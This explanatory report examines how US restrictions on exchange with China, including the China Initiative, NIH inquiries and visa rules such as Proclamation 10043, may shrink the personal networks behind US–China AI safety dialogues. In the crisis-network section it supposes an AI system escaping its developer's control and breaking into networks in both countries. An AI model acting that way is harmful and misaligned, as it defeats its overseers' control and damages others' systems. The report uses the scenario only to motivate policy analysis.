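# Restrictions on US–China scientific exchange and their effect on AI safety contacts

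## Why would ordinary scientific exchange matter for AI safety contacts?

Scientific exchange between the United States and China includes study abroad, research visits, jobs in the other country, shared conferences and joint research. It grew from almost nothing over forty years. Since 2018 both governments have restricted it on security grounds. The United States has used investigations, visa rules, export controls and conditions on research money, while China has controlled which researchers may travel and whom they may meet. Over roughly the same years, a small number of Americans and Chinese began meeting to talk about the dangers of advanced AI. Few of the restrictions are aimed at those meetings, but they may still make the meetings less common, because AI researchers get to know foreigners in much the same ways as other scientists do.

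The legal framework for US–China scientific exchange is a science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations. Article 3 covers the movement of scientists, scholars and students, the sharing of information, joint research, and joint courses and conferences (USC US-China Institute, *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*). In Article 7, each government promised its best efforts to let the other side's people enter and leave promptly. Article 6 made everything subject to each country's own laws, so either side could tighten those laws without leaving the agreement. The agreement lapsed for some months in 2024, was renewed for five years that December, and is still in force.

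The first Chinese group had arrived a month before the signing. It included 46 men and six women, all in their thirties and forties, according to the Chinese online magazine Sixth Tone. "Students" seemed an awkward word for people with established careers, so the president of Peking University called them visiting scholars. Students soon followed. *Characteristics of Exchange Participants*, a mid-1980s chapter in the book *A Relationship Restored*, puts their number at American universities at about 1,000 in 1979–80. By 2018/19 it had reached 369,548, according to the yearly census by the Institute of International Education (IIE, 2019). It fell to 254,458 in 2025–26, according to Higher Ed Dive's *International student enrollment fell 2.7% in 2025-26*.

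Joint papers grew faster still. Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2014), in *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science*, found 3 papers with authors in both countries from 1978 and 20,371 from 2012. By 2018, about 26% of American papers with a foreign co-author had one in China, twice the British share, according to NCSES's *Publications Output*, a US government statistical report. Wagner and her co-authors conclude that the growth came mainly from scientists' own interest in working with each other, and they guessed in 2014 that political opposition might make little difference to it. China had no programme comparable to the one for Russia, where the US government spent over $300 million a year on civilian science ties in the 1990s. Russia's share of American international papers still fell from 3.9% in 1997 to 2.4% in 2012.

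Throughout the exchange, far more Chinese students went to the United States than Americans went to China. In 2010/11, 157,558 Chinese students were in the United States and 14,596 Americans were studying in China, according to IIE's *Open Doors Fact Sheet* (2012). In the early 1980s, about two-thirds of the Chinese students came for science, engineering and health, while about two-thirds of the Americans went for the humanities and social sciences. American and Chinese scientists who knew each other from their training had therefore most likely met in the United States.

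That imbalance is also a large part of the security case against exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) calls Chinese study in the United States central to China's scientific advance. It also reports critics' argument that the Chinese state steered these ties to fill gaps in its own research and to build industries and military capabilities. In 2017 US patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. A student who makes friends in an American laboratory also learns about its research, and there is no obvious way to keep the personal contact without the transfer of knowledge.

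### AI safety contacts and the three tracks

AI safety contacts are the official and unofficial meetings, joint work and ongoing relationships between American and Chinese people that concern the risks of advanced AI. Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part, and the United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* gives the usual definitions. Track 1 is between officials, Track 1.5 mixes private experts with officials attending in an unofficial capacity, and Track 2 involves only private experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 as an example of Track 1.5. It brought together serving officials and officers, retired ones, and think-tank staff.

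Only Track 1 can commit a government to anything. The other two let people speak without their words becoming policy, and meetings can continue when officials have stopped speaking to each other. Most AI safety contacts are Track 2. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026) by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel. Official talks have been rarer, though the two presidents agreed in 2026 to resume them.

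The labels fit the American side better than the Chinese one. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, even when none of them represents it, because the state has more influence over universities and companies. They see the same asymmetry in the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of Western and Soviet scientists that people in this field usually cite as a precedent.

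### The crisis-network hypothesis

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into networks in both the US and China, and neither government knows whether the other launched it on purpose. Someone in Washington needs an explanation from someone in Beijing within hours, and a reason to believe it.

The hypothesis is that people who once studied or worked together are easier to reach and easier to believe in an AI emergency. Scientific exchange creates these relationships without anyone planning for emergencies. If so, limits on exchange today shrink the network that will be available later. This is plausible, but nobody has observed a US–China AI emergency in which old classmates made the difference, and the hypothesis depends on several assumptions that could each fail.

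Ordinary scientific exchange may matter because acquaintances made abroad can last after the stay ends. Some evidence supports this. Wagner and colleagues write that relationships from student days often continue after the student has gone home, and add to the pool of co-authors. NCSES offers educational ties as a possible reason for the high rate of joint papers. But writing a paper with an old colleague requires much less trust than taking his word about a runaway AI system while both governments are on alert.

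Personal contacts also help in a crisis only if they connect people in relevant positions. Of several hundred thousand students, only a tiny fraction will ever work at a leading AI laboratory or advise a minister, and a connection between two chemists would not help. Total student numbers are therefore a poor measure of how many useful contacts exist, and the two might not rise or fall together.

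Regular meetings may build enough acquaintance by themselves, although the hypothesis assumes that nothing can substitute for a shared past. USIP describes trust growing within the same Track 2 group over a period of years, with no shared schooling required. R. David Edelman has spent seven years in the AI dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) he described its setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". If a common fear of disaster is enough to keep people talking, a shared past matters less than the hypothesis suggests. Still, mutual interest may explain only why people attend, and they may need something more to believe each other under pressure.

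Finally, private contacts must be able to achieve something when governments have decided not to talk. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis hotline, but Kimmel recalls that the Chinese side did not connect the call. This is evidence that setting up a hotline is not enough, but it hardly shows that a friendship would have worked. If the refusal was policy, an old classmate in Beijing might also have been under orders not to answer.

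Scientific exchange adds to the network of US–China contacts slowly, as students become senior scientists, so cutting exchange now would mostly affect the network in ten or twenty years. If an AI emergency happened in the next few years, most people in the network would have met before the restrictions began. But the restrictions could also hurt this older network by making people who already know each other unwilling or unable to get in touch.

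### What a useful contact needs

A contact who could help in an emergency needs four things, and lacking any one of them probably makes the other three useless.

An AI safety contact needs current technical knowledge. Someone who last worked on AI in 2019 cannot tell a counterpart whether a strange behaviour in a new model is a known fault or an attack.

The contact also depends on knowing how a counterpart talks, as well as having a phone number. Learning this takes time, and is harder in an emergency. A senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) about a Chinese official who had proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans were astonished and asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked whether that meant one dead American. When recounting this later, the senior official still did not know whether the man had been joking. In the Track 2 talks on military AI, the Americans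 took a while to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently.

The contact must also be free to call, write or travel without breaking the law or fearing for their job. Fear alone can stop people from communicating even where the law permits it. This is usually called a chilling effect.

AI safety contacts also need participants whose own governments will listen to them. On the American side, this looks like the weakest of the four needs. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), argues that the Americans in Track 2 dialogues and the Americans who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. For instance, the Brookings–Tsinghua group wrote a joint glossary of AI terms, but no route exists for its definitions to reach the US standards agency. Li writes that Chinese participants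 are heard more easily at home, but their closeness to the state makes Westerners wonder whose views they are hearing. Kimmel polled seven former US officials with experience of China talks and six people from the Track 2 and AI safety world, and the second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic for official talks. This fits Li's account, but it is weak evidence because the poll covered only thirteen people, drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals. It is also unclear who in either government would deal with these participants. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), neither government has yet brought together the capacity to test models, authority over national security, and diplomacy.

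Different kinds of restriction affect different needs. The table is based on the text of each rule, so it doesn't show how much each rule has limited exchange in practice.

| Restriction | Needs it touches | Route |
|---|---|---|
| US investigations of researchers' China ties, such as the China Initiative of 2018–2022 | Freedom to communicate; a hearing | Scientists fear contact, and officials may distrust those who keep it up |
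| US visa rules | Acquaintance; technical knowledge | People who cannot enter do not meet, and miss conferences held in America |
| US export controls and research funding conditions | Technical knowledge; freedom to communicate | Limits on what people may share and which institutions they may work with |
| Chinese controls on travel and foreign contacts | Freedom to communicate; acquaintance | Researchers need permission to go abroad or to meet foreigners |

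The American who knows Chinese AI researchers best may be someone nobody in the White House wants to consult, precisely because of those ties. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants in these dialogues as improperly engaging with adversaries, which could damage their careers and credibility. Lifting every restriction on scientific exchange would not by itself solve this problem.

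### Why losses on two sides multiply

A tie between two people is usable only if both people are free to use it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 eligible people on each side meet all four conditions, which makes 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs. If American rules put half of the Americans out of reach and Chinese rules independently do the same to half of the Chinese, 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs remain. Three quarters of the pairs are lost, but counting only the American losses would put the figure at half.

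If one side loses a share *a* of its people and the other loses a share *b*, the share of ties that remains usable is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). So each government's openness is worth more when the other is open too. If Beijing let nobody talk, Washington would gain no usable ties by dropping all of its own restrictions.

The one-quarter figure assumes that the two sides' losses are independent and that everyone is equally well connected, and both assumptions are probably wrong. If everyone had a single friend on the other side and friends always dropped out together, losing half the people on each side would leave half of the ties. Unequal connections matter more. Suppose each side has a hundred people, ten of whom account for 60% of the connections while the other ninety share the remaining 40% evenly, and ties form in proportion to how well connected both people are. If each side loses only those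 ten, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the ties remain, even though 90% of the people do. If each side loses half of its people, about 5% of the ties remain when the ten are among those lost, and about 60% remain when none of them are. There is some reason to fear that the best-connected people will be among those lost, because investigations of foreign ties necessarily pick out people who have them.

The opposite correction applies if a few trusted ties are enough. If twenty friendships, with no person in more than one of them, each have a one-in-four chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or more than 99%. With four friendships, it is 68%. Losing three-quarters of the ties is therefore nearly harmless for a large network but serious for a small one, provided that any single tie is enough and the ties fail independently. If one order from Beijing or Washington cut off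 all the ties at once, twenty friendships would be no safer than four.

Guest and colleagues note that organisers of dialogues create more relationships by inviting new participants each time, and stronger ones by inviting the same people again. They expect the right balance to vary. It depends partly on the kind of emergency. A few people with standing in both capitals might be enough to carry a message between governments. Finding out what a particular company's model is doing takes someone who knows that company's engineers, and a handful of ties may not include such a person.

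## What did the China Initiative do to scientists with ties to China?

The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best-known American investigation of scientists' foreign ties. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched it, he said that Chinese economic espionage was rising rapidly and that "enough is enough". *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) reports that Sessions named universities and research institutions among the targets of this threat, alongside defence and intelligence.

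The suspicion had a basis, since Beijing had set goals in quantum communication, biotechnology and ten branches of manufacturing that called for a great deal of research. ASEE Prism (2022), an engineering education magazine, points out that this made American academics who work with China an obvious group in which to look for spies. Prosecutors also won some serious espionage cases. In November 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology from American companies.

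### From espionage to disclosure forms

Cases against professors usually concerned ties to China that they had not disclosed in applications for federal research money. Applicants must list their other funding and appointments, and some had left out a post at a Chinese university or a contract with a talent programme. These Chinese state programmes, the best known of which is the Thousand Talents Plan, recruit scientists working abroad. Prosecutors charged the omission as a false statement, or as wire fraud if the scientist had then received money. Neither charge requires proof that the scientist shared secrets. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Justice Department argued that scientists who hid their work in China were deliberately exploiting their employers and funding agencies.

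Andrew Lelling, a former chief federal prosecutor in Boston, said there were so many disclosure cases because espionage takes longer to investigate. That is probably true, but it also means that a programme under pressure to show results would bring mostly disclosure cases at first. Many more people were investigated than were taken to court. In 2020 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours, which comes to nearly 900 a year.

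Counts of the prosecutions differ, partly because the Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. MIT Technology Review built the most detailed database from the department's announcements, court records and interviews, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The reporters found 77 cases. About a fifth of the indictments concerned economic espionage, and three alleged that secrets had reached Chinese agents. In 19 cases the defendants were scientists suspected of joining the Thousand Talents Plan. Prosecutors accused 14 of them of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, but did not accuse any of the 14 of passing American intellectual property to China.

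Prosecutors won few convictions under the China Initiative. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) that they had won four convictions or guilty pleas in 16 espionage and trade-secret cases outside universities. They had won another four in university cases, without presenting evidence of espionage or theft in any of them. The legal scholar Rowe, who profiled eleven academic defendants in the *William & Mary Law Review*, also noted that the charges were not for espionage.

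Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, concluded that the programme had found too little crime to justify its expense and the distress it caused. Stoff (2025), the founder of a research security organisation, argued in Senate testimony that most of the threat falls outside criminal cases, because much of what China does to acquire American research involves no espionage. If he is right, the low number of convictions is poor evidence that little was lost. But his argument also counts against the China Initiative, since prosecutors cannot do much about transfers that break no law.

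### Four prosecutions

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, on 14 January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. MIT paid for his defence, and The Wire China reports that nearly 200 people signed a colleague's letter within about a week. On 20 January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges, after prosecutors concluded they could not sustain them.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic defendant to go to trial. Prosecutors said he had hidden a post at a Beijing university while doing NASA-funded research. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and the judge acquitted him that September. By then the prosecution was notorious for relying on false evidence.

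Franklin Tao's case lasted much longer, nearly five years. The FBI arrested Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, in August 2019, and in April 2022 a jury convicted him of wire fraud and making a false statement about his ties to a Chinese university. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions for lack of evidence. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the remaining conviction because the false statement could not have influenced any decision by the agencies that funded him.

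Only Charles Lieber's conviction stood. Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, was found guilty in December 2021 of lying to investigators about his ties to China. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) reports that he was also found guilty of leaving income from a Chinese university off his tax returns. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

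Chen, Hu and Tao all won their cases, but winning took between one and five years. That delay may have made the outcomes less reassuring to other scientists deciding whether to answer an email from Beijing.

### The health agency's inquiries

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran a parallel campaign that reached far more people. NIH director Francis Collins wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign money and influence on 20 August 2018, over two months before the China Initiative began. The agency then contacted universities about individual grant holders. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) counted at least 214 of these grant holders at 93 institutions by July 2021. About 90% of the cases involved resources or activities in China.

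Most of these inquiries never reached a court. By February 2019, NIH had referred 12 allegations to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to a press release cited in a letter by Senator Grassley. Most concerned undisclosed foreign affiliations. The usual penalties were administrative. NIH could suspend a grant, and a university could dismiss an employee, without proof of a crime. The inquiries are therefore harder to assess than the prosecutions, because no public trial tested the evidence. Some of the scientists may well have broken clear rules.

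NIH later acknowledged some of the damage. Its director Monica Bertagnolli, quoted in *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research, wrote that government actions had "the unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian American, Asian immigrant and Asian colleagues. She said the agency was working with universities to repair the relationship.

### The end of the programme, and attempts to revive it

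Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022 after a review. The law firm Skadden (2022) quotes him calling it "not the right approach". NextShark's *Justice Department ends Trump administration’s ‘China Initiative’ amid anti-Asian claims* reports that Olsen was mainly concerned about trust, because he believed that grouping cases under one country's name had led people to think the department applied a lower standard to defendants with ties to China. He thought this could harm national security by alienating communities that the Chinese government targets. He also considered the programme too narrow, and replaced it with a strategy covering threats from several states.

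By then, prosecutors in two cases had asked judges to bar any mention of the China Initiative because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy, ASEE Prism reports. The magazine describes the February 2022 change as a return to the original emphasis on espionage and trade secrets, but critics thought little had changed except the name.

Members of Congress have since tried to bring the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 180 for a bill to set up a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department with much the same aims, but the Senate did not take it up. House appropriators pressed for a revival again in 2025. Even when they fail, these attempts matter to scientists considering long projects with Chinese partners, because a later government might investigate collaboration that is lawful today.

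### What scientists said they feared

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) is the most cited evidence of a chilling effect. It reports a survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, nearly all tenured or tenure-track. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers (51% felt unsafe and 21% were unsure). Sixty-five percent worried about collaborating with China, 42% were afraid of conducting research at all, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% had considered avoiding them in future.

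The investigations were one of several reasons they gave. Two-thirds of those who felt unsafe cited government inquiries into researchers of Chinese origin, but almost as many cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which had grown during the pandemic. Among those avoiding grants, 84% said they might be legally liable for a mistake in a disclosure, and about two-thirds expected their work with Chinese colleagues to put them under suspicion.

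Of the roughly 920 people who answered the questions about universities, 80% recalled that their university had encouraged collaboration with China before 2018, and 3.4% said that it still did. The earlier figure may be too high because it relies on memory. Still, a drop that large suggests that many scientists had lost their employer's support for such work, regardless of how they felt about the FBI.

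Engineers and computer scientists, the group closest to AI, were more frightened than most. Xie and colleagues' regression results imply that their odds of being afraid to conduct research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists. Among past grant holders, their odds of thinking about avoiding federal grants were about 1.6 times as high, and fear accounted for that gap. They were no more likely to consider leaving the country. The survey left out people working in industry, and most leading AI systems come from companies. Company researchers who never apply for federal grants have less reason to fear a mistake on a grant form, so the results may not apply to the people who know those systems best.

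Xie and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and eleven professional associations, so the response rate is unknown. People who felt harmed by the China Initiative were more likely to answer, and respondents knew the survey's purpose, both of which would exaggerate the fear. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of the sample, compared with 18% of comparable academics in census data.

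Xie and colleagues take some reassurance from two 2021 surveys with similar results, one by the University of Michigan and the other by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The Arizona survey also included students and postdoctoral researchers.

| | Scholar Forum survey (Xie and colleagues) | Michigan survey | Arizona and Committee of 100 survey |
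|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2021 to March 2022 | July to August 2021 | May to July 2021 |
| Respondents | 1,304 faculty of Chinese origin | 295 Asian or Chinese faculty at five universities | 1,060 scientists with Chinese surnames, and 889 others |
| Response rate | Unknown | 32% | 6.8% |
| Fear | 51% felt unsafe, 21% unsure | 59% felt unsafe, 12% unsure | 50.7% of the Chinese group feared US government surveillance |
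| Federal money | 34% of all respondents had considered avoiding grants | 28% had considered avoiding grants | 38.4% of the Chinese group found funding harder to get because of race or origin |
| Leaving | 61% had thought about it | 32% had thought about moving to Asia | 42.1% of the Chinese group said that investigations had affected their plans to stay |

Frightened people may have been more likely to answer all three surveys, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The Michigan survey does give a lower bound. Even if everyone who ignored it felt safe, 59% of a 32% response means that about 19% of those invited felt unsafe. That would already be a lot of people, and the true share at those five universities was probably well above it.

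The Arizona survey is also the best source on what scientists had done. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16% of respondents who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Of these, 61% said they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. That is roughly one in ten of all those with recent China research, a substantial effect but far smaller than the 65% who told Xie and colleagues they were worried. The two figures come from different groups, and neither includes projects that scientists were too afraid to start.

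Evidence on grant applications is weaker. Xie and colleagues note that between 2011 and 2020, applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 28% among Asian American scientists, compared with 17% overall. But most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the gap may have other causes.

### Did more scientists leave?

Xie and colleagues also tried to count departures by searching data on over 200 million papers for authors with Chinese surnames whose first paper came from an American institution and who later published only from institutions abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published version, puts the number at 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021.

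Departures were already rising before 2018, so the China Initiative cannot account for all of the 75% increase. If that increase is from 2018 to 2021, there were about 1,500 departures in 2018, and growth accelerated from about 7% a year before the programme to about 20% a year after it began.

The acceleration is much harder to find in engineering and computer science. A table in the preprint version lists 77 moves from the United States to China in these fields in 2010, 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. Before the China Initiative, the number grew by an average of about 12% a year. If that rate had continued, 746 engineers and computer scientists would have moved between 2019 and 2021, and 744 did. If the number had instead kept rising by the same amount each year, the expected total would be 677, or 67 fewer than actually moved. There is little basis for choosing between the two projections,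 so these figures cannot show whether the China Initiative drove AI researchers out.

The timing of the departures also makes it harder to tell how many the China Initiative caused. Xie and colleagues dated each departure by the scientist's first paper from the new country, which may appear a year or more after the move. Many of the scientists counted as leaving in 2019 must therefore have decided to go before the first arrests. Later departures coincided with the pandemic, which delayed some moves and may have prompted others.

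Chinese universities were also offering more money, prestige and staff, and they continued to do so after the China Initiative ended. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had already left American posts for China that year. The best-known case in AI is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article jokingly thanked Donald Trump for sending him home, but that is hardly evidence of why he moved.

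Departures also matter less for AI safety contacts than for American science. A scientist who moves from Los Angeles to Beijing keeps his American acquaintances, and might become more useful as a contact in an emergency if he still feels free to call them.

American universities meanwhile kept hiring. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found that about half of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States had entered American academia after 2018. The paper treats this as a sign that tensions had damaged those who had entered earlier, but it is weak evidence for that. In any group that grows by 10% a year, the paper's own figure, about 49% of members will have joined in the past seven years even if nobody leaves.

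### What happened to research

Several groups of economists and political scientists have used the events of 2018 as a natural experiment. They compare scientists who had worked with China to similar scientists who had worked with other countries, and test whether the gap between the two groups changed after 2018. This comparison is valid only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. Work with other countries did not make up for the lost work with China. The decline did not differ between universities with and without publicly known investigations,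 so the inquiries seem to have affected many scientists who were not investigated themselves.

Twelve interviews help explain this. Two of the scientists had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one had nearly closed their laboratory. Others had faced no inquiry but felt they had to choose between federal money and Chinese colleagues, because any reporting error might draw intense scrutiny. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

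The pandemic is the main alternative explanation for the decline. Jia and colleagues respond that the decline began in 2019 and remains when they exclude papers about COVID. This argument is stronger for the number of papers than for citations, because a paper from 2019 collects many of its citations in 2020 and 2021. They also found larger losses in fields with more US–China collaboration and in fields that depended more on NIH money. China's closed borders could explain the first pattern just as easily as the investigations could. The second pattern is stronger evidence that the investigations contributed, because it is hard to see why the pandemic would do more harm to fields that depended on NIH money.

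In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to all of science and engineering. They matched 6,926 American-based scientists who had published repeatedly with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had worked only with other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. The funding figures don't show whether agencies turned these scientists down more often or the scientists stopped applying, as many in Xie and colleagues' survey said they wished to.

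Scientists with China ties were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still active, against 95% of other scientists, and the losses were concentrated in the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and computing. Many who stayed changed subject, including Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing subject protected scientists' funding in fields of low political sensitivity, but not in sensitive ones such as electronics and digital hardware, and it gave no measurable protection to scientists of Asian descent. For AI safety contacts, a change of subject could matter as much as a departure, because scientists who leave a sensitive field soon lose the ability to explain it.

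Aghion and colleagues compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by about 6% relative to the second group's, and the first group's papers in top journals fell by about 9%. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors outside the United States, but less eminent ones. The most cited third of researchers lost the most. Aghion and colleagues mention a similar study that found a considerably smaller effect, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

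This design accounts for the pandemic somewhat better, because COVID also disrupted work between China and Europe, but it does not isolate the China Initiative. Aghion and colleagues use the name for all the restrictions on joint research that the US government introduced in 2018, including the NIH inquiries, and their data run to 2021, when new visa limits were also in force. Nobody has separated the effect of the prosecutions from the effects of other events in those years.

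One of their results bears on the crisis-network hypothesis. After 2018, the chance that a Chinese researcher in the first group published with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, from a base of about 24.5%. The chance of publishing with an American co-author of more than five years' standing rose by 1.5 points. So old partnerships continued while fewer new ones formed, at least among researchers who already had strong American ties. Nobody has tested whether AI researchers behaved the same way, but if they did, much of the damage to the network would still be to come.

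## How do US visa rules limit who can study, work and meet?

Visa restrictions may have contributed as much as fear of prosecution to the loss of new partnerships after 2018, since a Chinese scientist who cannot enter the United States is unlikely to get to know researchers there. A Chinese graduate who wants a doctorate in AI from an American university needs an F-1 student visa, or a J-1 if they are on an exchange programme. American officials can refuse the visa or stop the student at several later points.

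### From application to first job

Students apply for a visa at an American consulate after a university offers them a place. Officers rarely cite security as the reason for a refusal. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* shows that in fiscal year 2024 they rejected 136 applications for temporary visas, from all countries, over espionage, sabotage or technology transfer. They rejected about 3 million because the applicant had not shown that they were entitled to a visa. Officers could also use that general ground to reject applicants they distrusted, so the first figure may undercount security refusals.

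Officers can also send applicants in sensitive fields through Visas Mantis, a check by several agencies for people who might illegally export technology with military uses. Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration law firm, reports that the wait has sometimes exceeded a year and that one client waited eight years. A delay of a few months can make a student miss the start of the academic year. The firm criticizes broad visa bans, but says these checks have caught scientists who hid their ties to the Chinese military.

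Border officers normally admit students for as long as the degree takes, an arrangement called duration of status. The visa may expire in that time without affecting the student's right to stay, according to Business Standard's *US student visa rule struck down* (2026). But a student who travels abroad after it expires needs a new visa to return. Visas issued after a Mantis check have limited validity, so a student may have to go through the check several times. The PIE News, an education news site, describes a doctoral student who visited her family in China, could not get a visa to return, and had to continue her course remotely. Students who hear of such cases have good reason to skip conferences abroad until they graduate.

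Science and engineering students can work for up to three years after graduating on their student visa, through Optional Practical Training. To stay longer, most need an employer to sponsor them for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The Trump administration wants to make both routes much more expensive. In September 2025 the president ordered a $100,000 payment for new H-1B petitions on behalf of workers abroad, and Business Today reports a proposal for fees above $100,000 on certain new petitions. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging universities a fee for each student on practical training. Business Today puts the fee at $70,000, and Higher Ed Dive at up to $100,000. Large AI companies could probably afford these fees for a researcher they wanted, but universities and small AI safety organisations might not.

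Permanent residence would remove most of these obstacles. Members of the Chinese Communist Party cannot get it, with limited exceptions.

### Proclamation 10043

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from entering on an F or J visa for graduate study or research if they have a link to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Federal Register's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) defines that strategy as action by or for the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. Past study, work or research at such an organisation counts as a link, as does receiving its funding, and officials need no evidence that the applicant has done anything wrong.

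The proclamation exempts undergraduates, permanent residents, and spouses of Americans. Officials can also exempt people in harmless fields and anyone whose entry would serve the national interest. The Secretary of State has sole discretion over who is covered.

The security argument for visa restrictions is that Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect intellectual property, and that people with military ties are the easiest to exploit or co-opt. Unlike prosecution, a ban based on affiliation can also stop transfers that break no law. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated six universities, including Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Its report, *From Ph.D. to PLA*, argues that visa policy is too weak and still lets Chinese defence organisations draw on American higher education.

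Applicants can't easily tell whether the ban covers them, because the State Department hasn't published a list of covered organisations or of harmless fields. A government fact sheet lists AI among the covered fields. The organisations most likely to be covered are the "seven sons of national defence", a group of universities with deep roots in the arms industry. The state-run China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* quotes a handwritten note on one refusal that gave the reason as attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the seven. But a State Department paper says that more than 150 Chinese universities hold credentials for secret weapons research, and Chodorow Law Offices notes that Tsinghua and Peking are among them. If visa officers applied the ban to every university with those credentials, they would shut out graduates of China's two most famous universities.

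Employees of Chinese companies may now be refused visas too. On 10 June 2026 the Pentagon updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which has 188 entries and includes Alibaba and Baidu. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to a listed company may lead to refusal, although some of these companies have few or no military contracts. This is a lawyer's forecast, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. If the forecast is right, a Chinese engineer who has worked on a leading AI model could be barred from a research visit because of the same job that would make the engineer useful in an emergency.

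The known number of refusals under Proclamation 10043 is fairly small. The State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under it by autumn 2020, and refused 1,964 in fiscal year 2021. The US broadcaster VOA calculates that those refusals were equal to about 2% of the visas issued to Chinese students that year, but the share among graduate applicants must have been higher, since undergraduates are exempt. Later State Department figures combine refusals under all proclamations that restrict entry, for applicants from every country. The totals for temporary visas were 1,209 in 2023 and 1,102 in 2024, so Proclamation 10043 cannot account for more than that.

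Those totals are at or below the bottom of the range estimated in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET. It estimated that the proclamation would affect low to mid-thousands of students each year, depending on how officials applied it. Officers may be applying it narrowly, or graduates of the best-known military universities may have stopped seeking visas, in which case the totals would understate the proclamation's effect.

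Proclamation 10043 remains in force until a president terminates it. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, and Chodorow Law Offices still treated it as current law in June 2026.

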